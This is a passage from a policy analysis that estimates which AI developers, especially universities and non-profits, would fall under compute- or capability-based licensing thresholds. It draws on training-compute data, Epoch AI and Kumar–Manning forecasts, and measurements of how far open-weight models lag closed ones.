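A factor of 1.5 is a small margin. If MBZUAI trained another 70-billion-parameter model like K2-V2, but on all 23.8 trillion tokens it used for K2-Horizon 32B, the run would take almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. The university already has the model design and the training text. It could have done this in 2026 but chose to spread its compute over six models, perhaps because smaller models are cheaper for other people to run.

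Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that retraining Apertus 70B would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three and a half years. Even if the team used every chip of that type on the Swiss supercomputer, with no loss of efficiency from spreading the work over them, the run would take about 17 months, and nobody else could use those chips during that time.

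The largest non-commercial runs have also grown slowly. The Abu Dhabi institute used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. Apertus, two years later, used less than twice as much, and none of the newer models in the tables used more than Apertus. Growth looks faster if Falcon is excluded as a special case. The next-largest early academic model, BLOOM from 2022, used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Apertus was about 17 times larger after three years. Either way, universities are not about to cross 10^26 FLOP by training larger models, and they are more likely to need a licence because a regulator lowers the threshold.

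The Center for AI Policy's 2023 threshold of 70% on the MMLU exam would already have covered these models. In the K2-V2 team's tests, the K2-V2 base model scored 74.3% before mid-training, and Olmo 3 32B scored 75.2%. Ettinger and colleagues measured 70.2% for the chatbot version of Apertus 70B.

### Small companies and pooled computers

Some companies train open models that closely resemble academic ones. Hugging Face built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that it was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages, which comes to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* names Zyphra as one of the few other for-profit developers of fully open models. A licensing rule that exempted universities and non-profits would apply to both firms,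 even though many of the researchers who use academic models also use theirs.

Volunteers with home computers are far behind. In 2026 the company Pluralis Research organised people over the internet to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days, joining and leaving throughout. They processed 500 billion tokens at 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary data centre.

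That is half a trillion tokens, and about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, the same machines would have taken about 80 days to pass a trillion tokens, but more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Pooled training has reached a trillion tokens with better hardware. In 2024 Prime Intellect, another company, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on that many tokens, using data-centre chips that about 30 contributors lent.

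The Pluralis method would be difficult for a licensing authority to regulate, whatever the size of the model. Each participant holds only one slice of the model during training, so nobody has the complete weights. It would not be obvious who had broken a rule against holding an unlicensed model, and a rule against training one would have to cover either the organiser or every participant. For now this is more a legal problem than a safety problem because the models are so small, but the organisers want the method to lead to open models at the frontier.

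### Where the computing comes from

Non-commercial developers rarely pay the full market price for a large training run. Most use a public supercomputer, a dedicated government grant, a rich donor's money, or computing time donated by a cloud company.

Apertus is the clearest example of the first. CSCS gave the project time on Alps, its main supercomputer, through a research grant. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The 70-billion-parameter run used up to 4,096 of them at once and about 6 million chip-hours in total, excluding time lost to breakdowns and early problems.

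*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it was to adapt Alps, which was not built for training large language models. The machine also serves climate modellers and many other scientists. Staff manually reassigned chips to the AI project so it could meet its release deadline. Preparing the text slowed the shared storage for everyone else, and a web-crawling job sent so many requests that outside internet providers mistook it for an attack. Faults in drivers and storage made the early runs unstable.

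These details suggest that delay could be a bigger problem for a university than paperwork. A company that owns its chips can use them for other work while it waits for a licence. A research group has a set period on a machine it shares with other scientists, and it might lose its turn if permission came late.

A non-profit trained Olmo 3 on a cluster set aside for the purpose. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for nine and a half days and then on 1,024 for another 35. The main run therefore took slightly under a million chip-hours. The whole process, including later training and testing, took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research.

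At the same hourly price, the 6 million chip-hours for Apertus would cost about $12 million. This estimate is above the $10 million that one participant in the 2023 dispute called a reasonable threshold for the cost of a training run. A cost threshold would also need a rule for valuing computing time that a public centre gives away, since Apertus cost its developers very little if only actual payments count.

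The German project used public money to rent its computing capacity. Soofi S trained on up to 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in a Munich data centre that Deutsche Telekom runs. Training took about 253,000 chip-hours between late March and mid-May 2026. Marin has relied partly on donated time on Google's own chips, through the company's programme for researchers.

In all these cases, somebody outside the research team controls the machines. That would help a regulator, who could ask a few supercomputing centres and cloud companies to check for licences. But a cautious centre could also refuse to host a legal project.

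### What ordinary academic groups have

The developers in the tables are not typical. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) provides the most useful evidence on everyone else. It surveyed academic AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024 about what hardware they could use. About 50 people at 35 institutions answered. The sample was small, and it was not random because respondents were recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in chat groups shared between universities.

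Very few respondents used cloud computing. Most depended on chips their institution owned, and the popular ones ranged from a $1,300 gaming card to the A100, a $19,000 data-centre chip. Only 17% said they trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

Eight A100s would have cost about $152,000 at those prices, a large purchase for a university laboratory. Running at a fairly typical 40% of their top speed, they would need about eight months to repeat the training of TinyLlama, the smallest run in the tables. They would take over three years to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than 30 years to reach 10^24. So nearly all academic groups could train whatever their own machines allow without reaching a compute threshold of that size.

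A trillion-token threshold is much easier to reach. The TinyLlama team planned to train on three trillion tokens in 90 days using only 16 A100s. The survey is also more than two years old, and newer chips do more computation per dollar.

Respondents to the survey reported what they could each use for a project, so the results give little information about the larger machines that a whole university or country shares. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes some of these. American researchers start with workstations and small clusters in their own laboratories, and can apply for hours on campus, regional or national supercomputing facilities. Some also use the internal clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, through joint projects or student internships. When academics use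 a company's cluster, the company would probably be the one to need the licence, and the academics would depend on its willingness to apply.

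## Databases and forecasts of models above compute thresholds

To work out what share of large models is non-commercial, we also need to count companies' models. The fullest public record of those comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose database of machine learning models goes back to 1950. Stanford's yearly AI Index and the two main forecasts of model counts all draw on this database, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used independent data.

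### How Epoch AI finds large models

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed the models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It first reviewed all recent releases from developers known to have enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). To find models from less familiar developers, it searched public leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

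This search could miss a large model that performed badly, and a newcomer could well produce one, since an inexperienced team can waste much of its compute. But a university would have needed a national supercomputer or a huge grant to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and it would very likely have publicized the result.

If a developer has published a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch AI can calculate the compute directly. Many companies publish neither, so Epoch estimates the compute of their language models from test scores. For each test, it uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score, and takes the median across the tests. Because newer algorithms get better scores from the same compute, Epoch fits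 the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To test the method, Epoch applied it to models whose true compute it knew, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Some errors put models on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores. When Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for a model that had taken 6.3 × 10^24. The simple formula gives that same 6.3 × 10^24 for Apertus 70B, the Swiss universities' model. An outsider could therefore mistakenly place a university's model above the threshold if the university kept its figures secret, but nearly all the large non-commercial projects publish theirs.

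Epoch could not use test scores for some models. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do a lot of extra computation when they answer, so Epoch assumed that o1 was built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, because Meta had reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for it. Epoch included generators that people preferred to Movie Gen if their developers also had more computing power than Meta's figure would require.

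### The developers of the 33 models

The search found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI named another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The table sorts the 33 by developer and shows which of them anyone could download by the end of 2025.

| Developer | Country | Models on the list | Open-weight models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | none |
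| Google | United States | 6 | none |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | none |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Llama 3.1-405B |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Grok-2 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | none |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | none |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | none |
| Huawei | China | 1 | none |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | none |

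All 12 developers are commercial companies, including the oil company Aramco, although the Saudi state owns most of it. The largest non-commercial model at the time, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, used a little over a third of the threshold compute. In mid-2025, a licensing rule starting at 10^25 FLOP would therefore have applied directly to no universities or non-profits, and to only four publicly downloadable models.

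The count of 33 is less certain than the list of developers. Epoch labelled ten of the entries speculative and gave no figure for eight of those. Another dozen models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so an error of the average size could put some of them below the threshold. The 22 doubtful cases could raise the total. They include Kling and Seedance, two Chinese video generators made by companies. A university is unlikely to be among the other 20, because the doubt usually arises when a developer has kept its training details secret.

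Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, although Epoch was still adding to its data files in November 2026. Some newer models almost certainly belong on the list. The news site Forkast described a run of Chinese open-weight releases in July and August 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 95 billion. By the formula, Kimi K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion training tokens and the Qwen model after about 17.5 trillion. MBZUAI, a university, used nearly 24 trillion for several of its K2-Horizon models, so it would be surprising if the two companies had used much less. A third release, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, has only 18 billion active parameters and would need about 93 trillion tokens, so it is probably well below the threshold. Kimi K3 and the Qwen model add to the number of open-weight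 models above 10^25 FLOP, but again the developers are companies.

### A threshold a hundred times lower

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, at least 324 known models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as on the 10^25 list. Only 156 of them counted as "notable", meaning that they advanced the state of the art, collected over 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to train, or had clear historical importance.

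By late November 2026, Epoch AI had flagged 521 of the 3,731 models in its database as possibly above 10^23. The flag includes doubtful cases, so the comparison with 324 probably overstates the growth. But the database has training compute for only 1,429 models, and Epoch AI describes its coverage as non-exhaustive. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new releases every week. Major models should appear in the database within two weeks, but others may not be added until a periodic literature review, and university models are more likely to be in this second group.

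*Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 open-weight models above 10^23 FLOP in June 2024, most of them below 10^24. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, the state research centre behind Falcon, had developed the largest. So non-commercial developers were already near the top of the open-weight field, though not near the top of the whole field.

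At least 16 released non-commercial models exceed 10^23 FLOP, according to their developers' own reports. That would be about 3% of the 521, though the true share is probably higher because 16 is a lower bound. Epoch's database records each developer's sector, so a fuller count is possible for the models it contains.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, sorts 95 notable models of every size from 2025 by type of developer. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), five were collaborations between industry and academia, one came from academia alone, and two fell under "other". Non-commercial developers therefore had some part in at most about 8% of the notable models, apart from minor contributions to company projects.

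The sector label depends on who wrote the paper. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia, so a company's paper with 20% academic authors counts as industry. This helps explain why Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, although only one notable model that year was purely academic.

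The notable list also seems to omit important non-commercial work. Stanford HAI attributes two of the 2025 models to Europe, one from France and one from the United Kingdom. That appears to leave out Switzerland's Apertus, which would have cost about $12 million at commercial prices and so should easily have passed the $1 million test. Its absence may only mean that nobody had added it by February 2026, when Stanford HAI copied the data for its index. Such counts do shift, as the index's online summary lists 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China, while the full chapter lists 50 and 30. An error of one or two models would barely change industry's share but could double or triple the academic share.

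### Epoch's forecast

A compute threshold that covers only a few companies today may cover more later. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed various thresholds by 2030.

The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year. Epoch multiplies the cost of the computing cluster by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. Epoch's inputs for early 2025 are a cost of about $3 billion for the leading clusters and $24,000 to $48,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip, including its share of the servers and cables. At $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each one achieves 40% of a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, the total is about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, the largest model on its mid-2025 list, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the method gives about the right size.

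Epoch then projects each input forward. In its median scenario, investment triples each year, chips become more efficient, and training runs get longer, which together make the largest run 4.6 times as big each year.

Epoch next estimates how much compute everyone else uses. It takes the models from 2010 to 2024 and expresses each one's compute as a fraction of the largest run's. In a typical year, a few models cluster near the top and many more are much smaller. Epoch assumes that this pattern will roughly continue, but adjusts it to fit a projection of how many models will be within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models per year, draws that many from the distribution, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

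Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

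The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. Even so, the count reaches 61, because more models keep crossing a fixed threshold after the leaders have passed it.

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. Epoch calculated that it would require about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone in 2030, compared with an expected total of around 100 gigawatts for all AI. Epoch had already halved the scenario's investment figure after an earlier version needed even more power, and it still calls the scenario unlikely. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, which is demanding but feasible.

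Epoch also tested its approach by using only data up to 2022 to forecast the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024. Its forecasts were off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5 on average, which is respectable given that the data came before GPT-3. However, an error of five is large when the true number is small.

Epoch expects 10^26 FLOP to go from a record in 2025 to the average for a notable model in 2030. A licensing rule with a fixed threshold at that level would by then apply to ordinary developers of notable models.

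### Kumar and Manning's forecast

A second forecast starts from the world's total supply of compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assume that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold each year. They average a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth, weighted at three-quarters, with the historical 6.3-fold growth in training compute.

They allot 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running finished models. Each year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the training share, a range based on past years.

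To divide up the training share, Kumar and Manning use a regularity in the data from 2017 to 2023. Let m be a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest run that year. The share of all training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is then about

m^k, where k is between 0.9 and 1.1.

If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and all smaller models share the other 10%. The next tenfold band down gets 9% of the total, and the one below that 0.9%. The simulation fills each band with models of random size until the band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning run it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

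The number of large models depends most on the assumed share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest run. A typical model in the top band uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's total, the band has room for roughly 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × s) models. That is about 6 models if the share is 50% and about 56 if it is 5%. Each lower band has a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models also use a tenth as much, so it holds the same number. History is a poor guide to the largest run's share, which was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022.

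These are the results for two fixed thresholds, counting all models released by the end of each year:

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the model against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell inside the 90% range. They had used the same years to set the model's inputs, so this was an easier test than Epoch AI's, which withheld the later years.

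The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, with Kumar and Manning at 24 models above 10^26 FLOP and Epoch at about 30, but a year later they are at 47 and about 80. One reason for the gap is that Epoch expects the number of notable models released each year to keep growing by 18%, while Kumar and Manning's simulation has about the same number in each tenfold band of compute every year. The simulation's count rises only because the largest run moves further above the threshold, so more bands fit between them.

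### Thresholds that move with the largest model

The same reasoning explains why Kumar and Manning get such different results for relative thresholds, which cover any model whose training compute is within a set margin of the largest model's so far. They tried three margins and counted the new models each would cover per year from 2025 to 2028.

| A model is covered if its compute is at least | New models covered per year, median | 90% range across the years |
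|---|---|---|
| About a third of the largest | about 7 | 2–17 |
| A tenth of the largest | about 15 | 6–35 |
| About a thirtieth of the largest | about 22 | 11–55 |

The medians hardly change from year to year. A regulator could staff for 15 applications a year much more easily than for a fixed threshold that covers 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

However, the simulation could hardly have given any other result, because the number of models in the top band depends on the largest run's share, and Kumar and Manning draw that share from the same range every year. Historical counts varied more, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They don't rise steadily, which gives some support for relative thresholds, but four years is a short record.

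None of these three relative thresholds would currently cover non-commercial developers. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the widest of the three rules would start at roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Apertus 70B used about 1/74 as much compute as Grok 4, which puts it below that threshold.

A relative threshold would also help slow-moving academic projects. It can never fall, because the compute used in the largest run so far can only grow. A team that planned a run below the threshold would therefore not discover halfway through that it now needed a licence. That could happen with a fixed threshold if the regulator lowered it to keep up with better algorithms.

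The drawback, as with the percentage-based threshold that a commenter proposed in 2023, is that the rule could stop covering dangerous models. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold each year, a model trained with a fifth of the largest run's compute would be at a twenty-fifth of the largest run's compute a year later, and a new model trained with the same amount of compute would no longer need a licence under the middle rule. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

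The regulator would also have to find out what the largest run is. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. That works only if companies have to tell the regulator how much compute they used, since several no longer disclose this publicly.

### The forecasts and 2026

Nobody has published a full count of models to check the 2026 forecasts against. The number of publicly known models above 10^26 FLOP is far below both forecasts. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 brought the total to three, and according to Epoch AI it was still the largest known training run in September 2026. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for the leading language models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer should have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

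Much of the gap probably comes from secrecy. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training dataset sizes and training time for several of their most compute-intensive models. Without those figures, outsiders can only guess a model's training compute from its test scores, and that method fails for reasoning models.

But some companies also changed how they used their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training if OpenAI had scaled it up as it had earlier generations. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for the previous model, GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5, one of the models a forecaster would most have expected to exceed 10^26, may have been below it, at least before later stages of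 training.

Two of Kumar and Manning's inputs now look somewhat too high. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, while Kumar and Manning assumed that AI's use of compute would grow 4.1-fold a year. When they tried about 3.7-fold growth instead, their median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 fell from 24 to 18. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If other companies do the same, the 40% that Kumar and Manning allot to training released models is too high.

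The forecasts seem to be holding up better for 10^25 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median implies 32 new ones over the whole year. However, both figures are predictions, not counts of models that have passed the threshold.

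Probably between a handful and a few dozen models were above 10^26 FLOP by late 2026, nearly all from large companies. A more precise estimate isn't warranted.

### Non-commercial developers in the forecasts

Both forecasts estimate the number of models but not who will train them, which matters because a licensing authority would deal with developers. On the mid-2025 list, 12 companies accounted for 33 models, or nearly three each. If that ratio held, the 235 models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 would come from about 85 developers. The ratio could easily change, and Epoch lists the number of developers as a subject for further work.

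The AI Index's shares don't apply to these totals because academic models are concentrated at the low end of training compute. A figure like 8% for notable models of all sizes doesn't mean that the academic share will be the same above 10^26, and on the 10^25 list it was zero.

The counts are also less reliable at lower thresholds, where non-commercial developers are most common. Both forecasts extrapolate from notable models, and Epoch AI warns that for thresholds a hundred or a thousand times below the largest run, the true total could be four or more times its projection. Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. With the strongest version of the correction, their median forecast for 2028 rose from 81 to 113 for models above 10^26 FLOP, but from 165 to 359 for those above 10^25. They also ran a milder version, but the paper reports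 identical results for it and an unrelated test, so one set must be a mistake. An official who relied on the median forecast to set a threshold well below the frontier could get twice the expected number of applicants, and many of the extra ones would be small.

Fine-tuned versions are missing too. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, but a law might count them separately. Epoch cites EU guidelines under which a modified model is distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. Few academic groups could afford that much compute for a model above 10^25 FLOP, but a law that also counted smaller modifications would produce far more licence applications than either forecast suggests.

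Public databases also omit models that nobody has announced. This would matter little if developers needed a licence only to release a model. If they needed one to train a model, the requirement would also cover failed runs and models that companies keep for their own use, so there could be many more applications than models in any public database. Most of the extra applications would presumably come from companies, since they do most of the large-scale training.

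Kumar and Manning also give reasons why a particular law might cover fewer models than they forecast. Their count is worldwide, but neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that a Chinese company trained and offered only in China. The count also includes image and video generators, which may not qualify as general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act.

We can estimate when non-commercial developers might cross these thresholds by extrapolating the growth in compute of their largest training runs. From BLOOM to Apertus, compute grew roughly 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate an academic run would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Measured from Falcon 180B instead, compute grew by only about a third a year, which moves the date to around 2035. The slower rate has fitted better in the 15 months since Apertus came out, as no larger non-commercial run is known. Even at that rate, a non-commercial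 run would pass the 10^25 threshold in early 2027.

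## Measurements of how soon open models match closed ones

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A law could instead require a licence for any model above a set level of capability. It would cover open developers as soon as their models reached that level, so its effect on them would depend on how far they are behind the leading companies. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind. But companies make those models, and the best university and non-profit models are much further behind.

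### How Epoch AI measures the lag

No single test works for comparisons over several years, because old tests become too easy and developers report results on different ones. Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and tests on one scale. Each model has an ability. Each test has a difficulty and a steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

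score = S(steepness × (ability − difficulty)),

where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should therefore get 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once, which lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

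For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's test for a significant difference was lenient. Epoch redrew its test results at random many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

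The two rules give different results for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. Its score of 151.6 is above GPT-5's (August 2025) but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so under the strict rule it had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. But its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the lenient rule it can count as matching Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

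### Lags on other tests

A regulator may care more about hacking than about an average over many subjects. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and by October the leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the difference between six months and seven means little.

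Two government bodies had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also set them a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a longer lag on the simulated attack than on the short tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with American models in hacking and general ability.

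Other studies have used different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the first day a public closed model had reached the score of the leading open-weight model. This method is close to Epoch's strict rule, so Raschka's result should be compared with the six-month figure, not the four-month one.

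| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January–May 2026 | The best on each day | Varies | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI, general ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
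| AISI, long simulated attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, task length, September 2026 | A fitted trend | A fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture photographs, September 2026 | The best tested | The best tested | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |

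The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days, to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its newer figures are lower. Epoch AI found that the lag grew, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months since. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's headline index until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin, whose company Doubleword works with open models, was half joking. Averaged over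 18 tests, the lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. When December 3 came, Raschka found a lag of three months, though on a different index.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models, and with how much compute

Most of these open models come from four Chinese companies: Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). Mozilla counts seven open-weight Chinese models among the ten that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Universities have a small part in developing these open models. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua University as a co-developer of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6.

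The next table gives training compute for several of these models. Where the developer has published active parameter and token counts, the figure is calculated from them with the usual formula. For instance, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for Kimi K3's, which is based on an assumed minimum of 16 trillion training tokens.

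| Model | Weights published | Basis for the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37B active, 14.8T tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32B active, 15.5T tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Epoch AI | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40B active, 28.5T tokens | 6.8 × 10^24 | 146.6 |
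| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Epoch AI | 9.7 × 10^24 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104B active, 16T tokens or more | 10^25 or more | – |

Every model except Kimi K3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below that threshold, so a law that counted slightly more of its later training could cover it. All the models, including Kimi K3, are far below 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level, six times as many as the German model Soofi S, which was trained on the most text of the non-commercial models.

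GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. That base has about 750 billion total parameters, almost the same as GLM-5, so its initial training probably took around 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training stages would have had to add nearly half as much again for GLM-5.3 to reach 10^25 FLOP.

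A compute threshold of 10^25 might therefore miss the open-weight model with the strongest known hacking ability, and a threshold of 10^26 almost certainly would. In another Epoch AI study, that model, GLM-5.3, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Closed models with general scores similar to Kimi K2.5's used far more compute. On Epoch's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead of xAI's Grok 4 (148.2 against 147.4) and two points behind GPT-5. If Epoch's estimates are right, it used about 1/86 as much compute as Grok 4 and about 1/11 as much as GPT-5. Epoch labels the compute figures for both closed models speculative, but even if they were a few times too high, both models would still have used more compute than Kimi K2.5. A 10^25 threshold would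 cover GPT-5 and Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

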